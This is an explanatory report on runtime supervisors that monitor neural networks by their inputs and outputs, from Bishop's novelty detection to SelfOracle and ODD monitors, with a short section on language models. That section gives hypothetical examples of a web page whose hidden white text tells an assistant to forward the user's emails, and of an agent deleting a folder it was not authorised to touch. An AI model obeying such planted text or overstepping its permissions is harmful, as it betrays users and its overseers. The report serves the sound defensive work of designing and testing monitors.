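# Runtime supervisors that judge a neural network by its inputs and outputs

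## What is a runtime supervisor, and where did the idea come from?

A runtime supervisor is a component that runs beside a neural network and decides whether the rest of the system may act on each of the network's results. Suppose a car's network was trained to read the road from camera images of a motorway in sunshine, and the car then drives into fog. The new image resembles nothing in the training data, but the network cannot decline to answer, and it may well return "lane clear" with a probability of 94%. The supervisor is meant to stop that result before it affects the steering or brakes. When it raises an alarm, the system switches to a fallback, such as a simpler controller or a human driver.

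High confidence in such conditions is common. Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021), in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, report that image classifiers often give high-confidence predictions on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, meaning data unlike the training data, and they list changed weather and changed camera set-ups among the ordinary causes in cars. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, simulated the motorway case itself, with several thousand sunny frames for training and foggy ones for testing. (They showed the frames only to a supervisor and ran no driving network, so their test leaves open how badly a real one would have steered.)

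Runtime supervisors are also called monitors, safety cages and guardrails. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) adds the names safety kernels, safety bags and emergency layers. The guard classifiers that screen the prompts and answers of language models have the same design.

### What the supervisor sees

The supervised model $f$, the network being monitored, maps an input $x$ to an output $f(x)$. The supervisor computes a single number, the anomaly score $s(x, f(x))$, and compares it with a threshold $\tau$. It accepts the output if $s(x, f(x)) \le \tau$. Otherwise, it rejects the output and raises an alarm.

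The function $s$ may ignore one of its two arguments. A supervisor that compares the camera image with the training images doesn't need $f(x)$, and one that reads only the model's stated confidence doesn't need the image. The 2019 paper *Towards Safe Machine Learning for CPS* (cyber-physical systems, or machines under computer control) describes a classifier check that uses both. The method divides the space of possible inputs into regions and gives a low score to regions with few training examples. It accepts a prediction only if the region's score and the model's confidence each clear a threshold. It checks both because a model can be right by luck on every example in a sparse region, so a confident answer there has little evidence behind it. This check still fits the definition if the anomaly score is the larger of the two shortfalls (each threshold minus its value) and $\tau$ is zero.

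"Output" here means whatever the model returns through its interface. If a classifier returns a probability for every class, the supervisor may use all of them, but if a supplier's programming interface (API) returns only the winning label, the supervisor has only that label to use. It may not use hidden-layer activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes between input and output. Much of the research uses a broader definition that allows access to these internal representations. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) sorts monitors by whether they observe inputs, internal representations or outputs. Ferreira and colleagues call a monitor "external" even when it reads internal representations, provided it acts independently of the model. This report treats monitors that need such access as a related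 family, not as supervisors.

A runtime supervisor is often restricted to a network's inputs and outputs because the people using the network can't access its internals. A carmaker that buys a pedestrian detector may receive it sealed, and a company that uses a model through an API receives only its answers. Neither can retrain the model. This limits how they can add a "reject option", which lets a model abstain from predicting. *Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks* (2023) divides reject-option methods by when the rejection rule is learned. Some train the rule together with the model, while others add it after the model has been trained. Only the second kind is available to a buyer who can't change the model.

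Separation also helps with certification. ISO 26262, the safety standard for automotive software, prescribes techniques such as source code review, but Henriksson and colleagues note that these do not directly apply to hundreds of millions of unexplainable weights. A separate supervisor with a narrow task is easier to specify and test, and engineers can replace it without changing the model. Ferreira and colleagues consider simplicity a key characteristic of safety monitors because it helps make them reliable.

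Another reason is that most classifiers are discriminative, meaning that they estimate $P(Y|X)$, the probability of each label given the input, but not $P(X)$, how likely such an input is to occur. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) concludes that a discriminative model can be used to reject ambiguous inputs, which lie between two known classes, but that rejecting novel inputs requires a separate rejector. The survey notes partial exceptions. For example, some researchers assume that low activity on every output neuron marks an unfamiliar input, which lets them reject novel inputs "up to some level". This assumption may not hold for every network, so it needs to be tested on each one.

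### Scores, thresholds and error rates

The simplest anomaly score for a classifier comes from its class probabilities. Most classifiers end with a step called softmax, which turns raw scores $z_i$, one per class, into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A network might give three classes, "lane clear", "vehicle ahead" and "obstacle", raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into probabilities $p_i$ of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Henriksson and colleagues, following earlier work by Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel, use $1 - \max_i p_i$ as the anomaly score, which is 0.064 here. If the raw scores were 1.2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be 0.472, 0.386 and 0.142, and the anomaly score would be 0.528. The hope is that unfamiliar inputs will also produce raw scores that are close together, and so a high anomaly score.

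The probabilities can be the same in fog as on a clear day. Softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores, so 14, 11 and 10 give exactly the same probabilities as 4, 1 and 0. It also assigns no probability to "none of these". If the score for "lane clear" in fog is three points above one alternative and four above the other, its probability is again 0.936.

Now take ten results from such a classifier. Five are acceptable and have anomaly scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.15 and 0.40. Five are unwanted, with scores of 0.06, 0.20, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.70; the 0.06 is the foggy image. With the threshold at 0.25 the supervisor rejects three of the five unwanted results, a detection rate of 60%, and one of the five acceptable ones, a false alarm rate of 20%. It lets through six of the ten, which makes its coverage 60%. Moving the threshold trades these figures against each other:

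| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| 0.50 | 40% | 0% | 80% |

None of these settings catches the foggy image. A threshold just below 0.06 would catch it but would also reject three of the five acceptable results.

The usual measure that does not depend on the threshold is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots detection rate against false alarm rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unwanted case scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. The ten results make 25 pairs of one unwanted and one acceptable case, and the unwanted case scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 0.80. Random ranking would give 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1.

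A good AUROC can go with a poor detection rate at the threshold used in practice. Henriksson and colleagues tested the softmax score on a network that classifies CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and used pictures from another collection, Tiny ImageNet, as the unwanted inputs. The AUROC was 0.857, but at a false alarm rate of 5% the detection rate was only 28%. The low rate may be partly due to the test, since Tiny ImageNet also contains animals and vehicles of kinds the network had learned. This overlap raises the question of which inputs should count as unwanted. Ferreira and colleagues stress that unfamiliar inputs can be safe and familiar ones dangerous.

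### From oil pipelines to cars

Christopher Bishop stated the problem in nearly its present form at a neural network conference in Amsterdam in September 1993. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), Bishop argued that industry was slow to adopt neural networks because nobody could easily show that a trained network would keep giving reliable outputs in routine use, and that novel input was an important potential source of error. Bishop described a quantitative measure of novelty, examined how it related to the reliability of the network's outputs, and applied it to monitoring oil flow in pipelines that carry several fluids at once. At about the same time, Smyth's *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems* considered novelty detection for fault monitoring at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where prior knowledge and training data might be enough to list only some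 of the possible faults.

Pomerleau's *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* applied the idea to road vehicles in the early 1990s. A network at Carnegie Mellon University steered a test vehicle from images of 30 by 32 pixels. Pomerleau gave the network a second set of outputs and trained it to reconstruct its input image there while also steering. Because it had few hidden units, it could reconstruct well only the sort of road it had been trained on. The reconstruction error was $1 - \rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the image and its reconstruction. Over a quarter of a mile that began as a single lane and became a two-lane street, this error had a correlation of 0.92 with the steering error (the gap between the network's steering and a person's). The system used the reconstruction error to set the vehicle's speed and to choose between networks trained for different roads.

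A single quarter-mile is weak evidence, and Pomerleau attributed the success to the small hidden layer and the narrow range of training situations, neither of which modern networks have. The method is also not quite a supervisor as defined above, because it reconstructs the image from the model's own hidden layer and needs a model trained with the extra outputs. It would be a supervisor if a second network did the reconstruction from the image alone.

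*Combining Traditional and Neural-Based Techniques for Ink Feed Control* (Englund and Verikas, 2007) describes an early example of the complete arrangement, with a check on the model, a switch and a fallback. The ink in a newspaper press could be controlled either by a controller that used several neural models of the printing process or by an integrating controller, a conventional device that adjusts the ink based on the sum of past errors. In the experiments, the neural controller did better within the region its training data covered, and the integrating controller did better outside it. The check therefore had to determine, while the press was running, whether the press was operating within that region.

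They found out by watching prediction errors. As Henriksson and colleagues summarise the design, a "direct" neural model predicted what the press would produce, and the system compared this prediction with sensor measurements. An "inverse" model worked out the control signal for a desired result. The inverse model turned out to have trouble when the direct model predicted badly, so a large gap between predicted and measured output warned that the control signal might also be unreliable. The integrating controller then took over and brought the process back into the desired range. This method didn't require looking inside either network. Unlike most later systems, however, the press provided the true value soon after each prediction. A car that has failed to recognise a pedestrian gets no such measurement, or gets it too late.

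Automotive engineers, meanwhile, approached the problem through ordinary software. *Safe automotive software* (2011) warned that driver assistance functions built on complex algorithms could be very difficult or even impossible to certify under ISO 26262. Henriksson and colleagues cite it among the sources of the "safety cage" architecture, in which a simpler component keeps a complicated function within safe limits. For some hazards, the limits are easy to write down. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a mobile robot that must not hit anyone. Its monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle.

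That works as long as the monitor has reliable information about its surroundings. Ferreira and colleagues observe that traditional monitors often assume this, but the assumption no longer holds once a neural network supplies the information. The laser cannot replace the network either, because it detects objects without identifying them. If an emergency braking system should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down for a moving vehicle, the laser cannot determine which response is needed, and a car that stops for every object is hardly usable. The monitor therefore has to check the perception network itself.

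In 2019, Henriksson and colleagues made that move explicit by calling for a supervisor that performs novelty detection continuously while the vehicle drives. When the input does not resemble the training data, the supervisor redirects execution to a "safe track" built without machine learning. Engineers could then certify the safe track by conventional means, even if some of the network's behavior remained unproven. The paper mainly presented a framework for comparing supervisors, because without one nobody could tell which of them worked, if any.

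They also pointed out that many of the best candidates for the supervisor are themselves neural networks, and questioned whether having one network watch another makes the system any safer. They called this a catch-22 and left it open, noting that redundancy, the use of two independently built components with similar functions, is common practice in safety engineering. Redundancy helps only to the extent that the two components fail on different inputs. Two networks trained on data from the same sunny motorway might well both fail in fog, and the only way to find out is to test them in fog.

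## What kinds of unwanted behaviour should a supervisor catch?

Before anyone can test a supervisor, they have to decide whether it should reject inputs that differ from the network's training data, inputs that the network gets wrong, or both. A network can classify a foggy image correctly even if its training data contained no fog, and it can misclassify a sunny image similar to those it was trained on.

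*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) proposes a classification that combines work from safety engineering and machine learning. An input is an ODD violation if it falls outside the operational design domain (ODD), the written conditions under which the system should work. An input inside the ODD is out-of-distribution (OOD) if the scene's appearance or content differs from the training data. If neither applies and the model still gets the input wrong, that is an in-distribution error. This last category includes errors that an adversary provokes with a doctored input.

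### One runway detector, five kinds of trouble

The paper applies the scheme to a network that draws a box around the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The ODD requires a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, in clear daylight without fog or rain. The aircraft must also be inside the approach cone of exactly one runway. The cone limits six numbers, including the distance to the runway (0.08 to 3 nautical miles) and the sideways angle from the approach line (at most 4°).

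An aircraft 2 nautical miles out and 6° to the side is roughly 390 metres off the line, but the cone allows only about 260 metres at that distance. The network may well still find the runway, but its designers did not intend it to work from there. A supervisor can catch this violation with a simple rule if it receives the aircraft's position as well as the image.

Suppose the aircraft is back inside the cone on a clear day, but the camera has drifted out of focus. The scene is similar to those in the training data, but the pixels look different. Researchers call this a covariate shift. Sensor noise has a similar effect. Simple image statistics, such as brightness or the number of sharp edges, may reveal either problem.

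Those statistics may not help when the content changes, which researchers call a semantic shift. Suppose every runway in the training data was dark asphalt and the aircraft approaches a correctly marked runway of pale concrete. The image is sharp and normally lit, so the supervisor needs to compare what it shows with what the training images showed. Ferreira and colleagues give two road examples: a pedestrian detector trained in summer and used on people in winter clothes, and an overturned truck. They classify objects of a category the model has no label for, such as a dog on the road, separately as novelty. Dario and colleagues count these as changed content too.

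An in-distribution error is a mistake on an ordinary input. Suppose the true runway box is 100 pixels wide and 40 high, and the network draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Here that is 3,200 / 4,800, or 0.67. Dario and colleagues require 0.7, so they would count this as an error, but it would be a correct detection under the more common threshold of 0.5.

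Finally, an attacker could make the box jump to a taxiway with changes to the image too small for a pilot to notice. The network's confidence may still be high.

The boundaries between these kinds are less clear than the scheme suggests. Fog violates the written ODD, but the dataset has no weather records, so the experiment's ODD monitor checked only the cone, and foggy images were used to test the OOD monitor. Training data can also fall outside the ODD. Only 7,868 (64%) of the dataset's 12,212 training images lay inside the cone, and Dario and colleagues removed the rest before training. If they had kept them, an image could have resembled the training data and still violated the ODD.

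The term out-of-model-scope (OMS) also has no settled meaning. In this report, an input is OMS if the particular model being supervised gives a wrong result on it. Dario and colleagues also use the term for any monitor that reads the model's outputs or internal values. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), an input is out of scope when the network's internal representation lacks the features its prediction should rest on, which nobody can check from inputs and outputs alone.

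### Strange inputs and wrong answers

The OMS idea comes from Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They argue that because a supervisor exists to stop errors, researchers should judge it by the errors it stops rather than by how well it detects unfamiliar inputs.

Let $\Omega(x)$ be the right answer for input $x$. The scope of a model $f$ is the set of inputs it gets right:

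$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

A perfect supervisor accepts everything in $D_f$ and rejects everything else. OOD detection replaces $D_f$ with $D_{ID}$, the set of inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Guérin and colleagues regard this as a proxy, which rests on the belief that a network has learned what its training data contain. The proxy doesn't depend on the model, so replacing $f$ with a better network changes $D_f$ but not $D_{ID}$.

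An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector can reject a good answer when the model generalises to an unfamiliar input. It can also miss an error when the model fails on an input much like its training data. Missing an error is worse for safety than rejecting a good answer.

$D_{ID}$ also has no clear boundary. Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs from CIFAR-10 and ran a standard classifier on them. Its accuracy was 93.7% on the originals and fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. No brightness factor obviously marks the point where the pictures become "out of distribution", and a supervisor that rejected every picture at factor 2 would discard about four correct answers for every error.

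A proxy makes sense when the real target is hard to measure. They point out that the target is easy to measure here, because test images come with labels, so a researcher can run the model and count its mistakes.

To measure how far the proxy falls short, they used three common datasets, CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100, and SVHN, which contains images of house numbers. They paired each with nine sets of unusual images. Three sets contained classes the network had never learned, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated copies, and three came from standard adversarial attacks. Testing two network designs on each pairing gave 54 scenarios. They then simulated a perfect OOD detector, which was easy because they knew where each image came from, and measured how many of the network's errors it would stop.

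The supervisor should do best on images of unknown classes, where every answer the network gives is bound to be wrong, but its median detection rate for errors there was below 93%. It missed more errors on altered and adversarial images, and it also rejected many correct answers on those images.

The test may overstate the share of errors an OOD detector would stop in use, because few systems meet unknown classes in half their inputs. If a classifier with 93.7% accuracy receives 10,000 ordinary images and 10,000 of unknown classes, it makes 630 errors on the ordinary images and 10,000 on the others. A perfect OOD detector stops 94% of these errors, missing only those on ordinary images. With 10,000 ordinary images and only 100 of unknown classes, the same detector stops 100 of 730 errors, or 14%.

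Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors. Two used the softmax probabilities or a related score from the raw outputs. Two combined those scores with ReAct, a method that clips large values in the last layer. The other two measured how far hidden-layer values lay from those seen in training. Only the first two are supervisors in the sense used here. The ranking depended on whether the monitors were judged on detecting OOD inputs or errors. For example, Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors, but the OOD comparison did not show this. A team that picks its supervisor by OOD ranking may therefore miss one that catches more errors.

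The same reasoning suggests fitting a monitor only to training examples that the network classifies correctly. This takes almost no extra work, but designers usually include the misclassified examples as "normal" too. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. When Guérin and colleagues left such images out, the average detection rate of a simple version of Outside-the-Box rose slightly, from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of its alarms that were justified.

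The claim that model scope has an unambiguous definition holds for classifiers, where an answer is right or wrong. It is weaker for the runway detector, where what counts as an error depends on whether the threshold is set at 0.5 or 0.7.

### The case for rejecting what is unfamiliar

The argument is convincing as a rule for testing supervisors, but it doesn't specify what a supervisor should look for. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) observes that the right answer is not available while the system runs, so every method of catching errors has to be indirect. A supervisor can check whether an input is unfamiliar without knowing the right answer, and even before the model has processed the input.

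There is also a reason to reject a strange input that the model gets right. Confidence in a network rests mostly on its test results, which are weak evidence of how it handles inputs unlike the test data. Suppose engineers find ten images of some odd condition and the network gets all ten right. If the images are independent, that result is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate as high as 26%. A cautious engineer would want the supervisor to reject such images until there is more evidence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that detecting a run of unfamiliar inputs can also prompt engineers to retrain the model and revise its safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough.

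Dario and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the 2022 paper, accept this precaution. They acknowledge that their OOD monitor rejects images the network would have handled well, but consider this acceptable because such images are rare in practice. That depends on the place, since at an airport that is hazy for half the year, the monitor might reject so many images that pilots soon switch the system off.

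The two positions are closer than they seem, because Guérin and colleagues describe OOD and OMS as ways of evaluating a monitor, and their argument doesn't rule out using unfamiliarity as a signal. The remaining dispute is whether rejecting a correct answer on an unfamiliar input counts as a false alarm. It does if the aim is to stop errors, but not if the aim is to keep the model within the conditions for which there is evidence. A test report can let readers decide by listing rejected errors separately from correct answers rejected because the input was unfamiliar.

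*Tutorial* (2019), an overview of safe and reliable machine learning, describes a way to use both ideas. The method checks whether the input is close to training examples and whether the model was accurate on the examples nearby. An input can pass the first check and fail the second if the model was often wrong on those examples.

Some detectors described as OOD detectors don't measure unfamiliarity well. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) criticise methods that infer unfamiliarity from a classifier's uncertainty or its internal features. A classifier can be uncertain whether a blurred image shows a cat or a dog, even though both animals are familiar. Tests that mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and count errors on both, would expose such confusions, but *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) describes this joint evaluation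 as under-explored.

### When a wrong output becomes a system failure

A wrong output may do no harm. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the supervisor SelfOracle, defines a network as misbehaving if its outputs cause the whole system to breach its requirements. For self-driving cars, the paper concentrates on collisions and leaving the road, though its definition also covers an uncomfortable ride.

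They needed this definition because a steering network has no single right answer for each image. The best angle is usually unknown, and even if it were known, someone would have to decide how large an error, in degrees, counts as wrong. They argue that it is more realistic to ask whether a series of inaccurate outputs leads to trouble.

A car travelling at 30 km/h with its heading off by 2.5° for 2.7 seconds covers 22.5 metres and drifts sideways by $22.5 \times \sin 2.5° \approx 0.98$ metres. It can steer back safely on a straight, empty road with a wide hard shoulder, but it would hit a barrier half a metre from its side on a bend. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, used these figures to set their limits, accepting an average steering error under 2.5° on recorded images and a drift under about a metre in a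 simulated drive.

They ran three steering networks through 90 simulated scenarios each. In 194 of the 270 runs, the average error on recorded images was acceptable, but in 150 of those the car drifted too far when the network drove. In one scenario the error on every image was under 1°, yet small errors accumulated until the car was more than 1.5 metres off the lane centre. A supervisor that judges each steering angle on its own might have rejected none of them. The reverse case, a large average error with a safe drive, occurred only twice, and both times the road was too short for the car to drift further. These results give little support to the idea that large, persistent errors are often harmless.

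The timing of an error matters too. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) compared two networks with similar average steering error in a simulated town. One completed most of its trips. The other could drive straight for a while but crashed on every trip, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. *LaWanle* (2026) reports a related weakness at junctions. On one simulated turn that a car normally completed, rotating the car by 4° at the entry sent it off the road. The experimenters imposed this error, but a network's own steering could put the car in the same position.

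The same holds for networks that detect objects. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety cases for perception, notes that missing a vehicle may be hazardous if it is close to the car and benign if it is far away. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) counts a missed vehicle as relevant if the car would probably hit it on its planned path. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) concludes that no universal threshold can separate safe from unsafe errors in position and speed, because the safe limit depends on the situation.

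Ideally, a supervisor would step in only for hazardous errors, as *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) puts it. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin et al., 2025) aims for this by predicting where the vehicle will go and checking whether the path would break a formal safety rule. But this takes information about speed, surroundings and plans that a single image and a single output don't contain. A supervisor without that information can at best estimate whether the output is wrong, and will sometimes stop the car over an error that didn't matter. An unnecessary stop on a motorway can itself cause an accident.

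### What changes with generative models

A language model rarely has one right answer $\Omega(x)$ for an input $x$, so we have to define "wrong" another way. The definition by Stocco and colleagues is easier to apply to language models. The operator writes down requirements, and the supervisor looks for outputs that would breach them.

The most obvious breach is forbidden content. If a user clearly asks how to make a poison and the model gives accurate instructions, neither an OOD detector nor an error detector has grounds to flag the exchange. To catch it, the supervisor needs a written policy to compare the text with.

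Unsupported claims are closer to ordinary errors. A model that summarises a patient's file might add an allergy that the file doesn't mention. The supervisor can catch this by comparing the summary with the file. If the user asked a general question and supplied no document, the supervisor needs another source to check against.

Instructions hidden in the input resemble an adversarial attack. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page contains an instruction in white type for the assistant to forward the user's emails. The words are ordinary and are suspicious only because they come from the page rather than the user, so a supervisor needs information about where each part of the input came from.

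Models that act can also go beyond what anyone authorised. An agent told to clear out one folder might also delete a second to free more space, and make no errors in doing so. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, describes a check for similar behaviour in robots, a filter that rejects a proposed movement into a restricted area. The filter needs up-to-date information about the robot's surroundings as well as the rules. Rejecting the movement may not be enough, because a robot that is carrying a mug has to put it somewhere before it stops.

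The table lists each kind of unwanted behaviour with evidence that could reveal it. For errors on ordinary inputs, the evidence comes from the indirect methods in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception*, except those that require access to the network's internals.

| Kind | Example | Evidence that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| ODD violation | Aircraft 6° to the side of the approach line | Position, weather and time of day, checked against the written limits |
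| Changed appearance | Camera out of focus | Brightness, sharpness and noise compared with the training images |
| Changed content | Pale runway after training on dark ones | A comparison of what the image shows with what the training images showed |
| Error on an ordinary input | Runway box in the wrong place | Low confidence, disagreement with another sensor, a physically impossible result, or a sudden jump between images |
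| Adversarial input | Tiny changes that move the box to a taxiway | An output that changes when the supervisor slightly alters the image, or disagreement with another sensor |
| System misbehaviour | Small steering errors that add up on a bend | Outputs over time, together with speed, position and planned path |
| Forbidden content | Accurate instructions for making a poison | The prompt and answer, compared with a written policy |
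| Unsupported claim | An allergy missing from the patient's file | The answer, compared with the source document |
| Hidden instructions | White text on a web page | The origin of each part of the input, and actions unrelated to the user's request |
| Unauthorised action | Deleting a second folder | The proposed action, compared with the permissions granted and the current state of the system |

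## What can be told from the input alone?

From the input alone, a supervisor can only measure how far the input, or the situation it came from, departs from what the designers planned for or used in training, so it can't recognise a wrong answer.

### Checking the operating conditions

The simplest checks use operating conditions such as height and speed, not the image. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a supervisor of this kind, built for a drone that stood in for an air taxi. The drone carried a network for detecting people around the landing pad in images from a downward-facing camera. The operating conditions had four limits: a height of 20 to 50 metres above ground, a speed of at most 10 m/s, a camera angle within 10° of vertical, and a position inside a permitted area.

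Each limit controls something that affects the image. A person seen from 80 metres covers about a quarter as many pixels as one 40 metres away. High speed can blur the image, and a tilted camera shows people from an unfamiliar side. The permitted area kept the drone over a small part of an airfield, where the background was uniform and no trees or houses came into view.

The team flew twelve flights, eleven of them over mannequins, and deliberately broke the limits on several, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45°. In a random sample of 587 images, the network found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. Among the images taken within the limits, these figures rose to 87% and 96%. The size of the gain depends on how many flights broke the limits, so the gain in ordinary service may differ.

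The limits came from the available training data and engineering judgment. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* instead proposes learning a monitor that predicts from a sequence of observations whether the system is about to leave its ODD, which could give the fallback more time. But neither approach can react to something that no sensor measures, such as dirt on the lens.

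### Measuring the image

Dirt on the lens does change the image. Torens and colleagues therefore compute four properties of each image, which they chose after interviewing experts on environment perception. Each lies between 0 and 1:

- Brightness is the average grey value divided by 255, the value of pure white.
- Saturation is the average strength of the colours, which haze reduces.
- The amount of edges is the share of pixels at which a Laplace filter, which responds to abrupt changes in brightness, returns at least 25.
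- Entropy measures how evenly the image uses the 256 possible grey values, and serves as a substitute for contrast.

If $p(i)$ is the share of pixels with grey value $i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{i=0}^{255} p(i)\log_2 p(i)$$

Dividing the entropy by its maximum, 8 bits, puts it on the same scale as the others. An image that is half black and half white has an entropy of 1 bit, or 0.125 on that scale.

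The designers next compute the four properties for every training image and fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to each property. They then choose a quantile beyond which there are too few training images to justify trust. Dario and colleagues, who adopted the method for their runway detector, suggest 1% as an example and reject an image if any one of its properties is too extreme. If each check independently rejected 1% of ordinary images, the four together would reject $1 - 0.99^4$, or 3.9%.

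Separate checks can miss an unusual combination. Suppose entropy and edges have a correlation of 0.9 in the training images, because detailed scenes usually have plenty of both. A new image has an entropy 1.5 standard deviations above average but an edge value 1.5 below. Neither is extreme, yet the combination is very unusual. Torens and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance for such cases:

$$d = \sqrt{(v-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (v-\mu)}$$

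Here $v$ contains the image's properties, $\mu$ their averages in training, and $\Sigma$ their covariances, which describe how the properties vary together. The new image has a distance of 6.7. If both values were 1.5 standard deviations above average, the distance would be only 1.5.

For the last flight, the team put three layers of clear adhesive tape over the lens. Brightness, saturation and entropy stayed much the same, but the edge value never exceeded 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 on the other flights. Any threshold between those values would have separated all the blurred images from the others. Heavy blur is an easy case, though, and the paper gives no detection or false alarm rate for the beta method itself.

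The four properties also contain very little information about content. Shuffling all the pixels of a photograph would leave its brightness, saturation and entropy unchanged. A better choice of properties may help. *Ensuring Safety of Deep Learning Components Using Improved Image-Level Property Selection* (2025) reports that a monitor using systematically selected properties can filter out images that violate the ODD or are out-of-model-scope. For some systems, though, image quality is the main concern. *Monitoring runtime input data distribution for the safety of the intended functionality* (2025) proposes an image-quality model for uses such as farm machinery, which may fail to detect obstacles in bad weather.

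### Reconstructing the image: SelfOracle

An autoencoder can learn patterns that nobody has listed in advance. It is a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and tries to rebuild the image from that code. The code is too short to store every pixel, so the network has to rely on patterns in its training images, such as the usual shape of a road. It should therefore rebuild unfamiliar images less accurately, and the reconstruction error can serve as the anomaly score.

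Pomerleau's early version of this idea used the steering network's own hidden layer. SelfOracle, the 2019 supervisor by Stocco and colleagues, uses a separate network and needs only the camera image. Its error is the average squared difference between the image $x$ and the reconstruction $x'$, over width $W$, height $H$ and the $C$ colour channels:

$$e = \frac{1}{WHC}\sum_{i,j,c}(x_{ijc} - x'_{ijc})^2$$

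The team recorded 124,638 images while driving around three simulated tracks in good conditions, and trained several kinds of autoencoder on them. To set the threshold, they needed to know how large the error becomes in normal driving. They assumed that the error at each pixel roughly follows a normal distribution, in which case the average of the squares roughly follows a gamma distribution:

$$f(e) = \frac{\beta^\alpha}{\Gamma(\alpha)}\,e^{\alpha-1}\exp(-\beta e)$$

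For a variational autoencoder, which represents each image by a probability distribution over codes, the best fit had a shape $\alpha$ of 15 and a rate $\beta$ of 392. This gives an average error of $15/392 = 0.038$ and a standard deviation of 0.010. A threshold of 0.065 gives a false alarm rate of 1%, because only 1% of the fitted distribution lies above it. For a rate of 5%, the threshold is 0.056.

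SelfOracle compares the average error over several recent frames with this threshold, because one odd frame rarely affects the driving. For example, with a three-frame average and a threshold of 0.065, errors of 0.04, 0.10 and 0.04 average 0.06 and cause no alarm, but errors of 0.06, 0.07 and 0.08 average 0.07 and trigger one. Averaging delays the alarm when conditions change suddenly.

Three existing steering networks, DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur, then drove two laps of each track in eight conditions, for a total of 72 simulations. One condition was normal, four each added one of a day-night cycle, rain, snow or fog, and three combined the day-night cycle with one kind of weather. The weather grew stronger and weaker over 60 seconds, so each part of a track appeared in both mild and severe weather.

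Stocco and colleagues divided the recordings into windows of about three seconds. They counted a detection if SelfOracle raised an alarm in a window that ended at least four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. They counted an alarm in a window with no such failure ahead as a false alarm, and treated consecutive false alarms as one. The table gives the results for the variational autoencoder.

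| Driving model | Nominal false alarm rate | Failures detected | False alarm rate, unexpected conditions | False alarm rate, normal conditions | Alarms in unexpected conditions that preceded a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 5% | 149 of 196 (76%) | 13.4% | 4.2% | 33% |
| DAVE-2 | 1% | 107 of 196 (55%) | 5.8% | 0.3% | 37% |
| All three | 5% | 405 of 526 (77%) | 11.9% | 4.6% | 28% |
| All three | 1% | 294 of 526 (56%) | 5.2% | 0.2% | 32% |

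With DAVE-2 at the 5% setting, SelfOracle caught three quarters of the failures, but no failure followed two thirds of its alarms in unexpected conditions. In normal conditions, it raised false alarms in 4.2% of three-second windows, or roughly one a minute, which few drivers would tolerate. The 1% setting reduced this to about one every 15 minutes, but SelfOracle missed nearly half of the failures.

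The paper's main claim is that SelfOracle can predict 77% of failures, up to six seconds ahead. In the detailed results, it detected 77% at the 5% setting, where the measured false alarm rate in normal driving was 4.6%. At the 1% setting, it detected 56%. The introduction reports the 77% with a 1% false alarm rate in normal driving, which these results don't support.

Stocco and colleagues repeated the analysis with windows further from the failure, and SelfOracle's performance fell only slightly, even at about six seconds before it. They warn that this may partly reflect the simulation, in which the weather worsened gradually. An alarm six seconds before a crash in heavy rain may be a response to the rain rather than to the coming failure. The researchers ran SelfOracle on recordings, so the test can't show how many crashes its alarms would have prevented.

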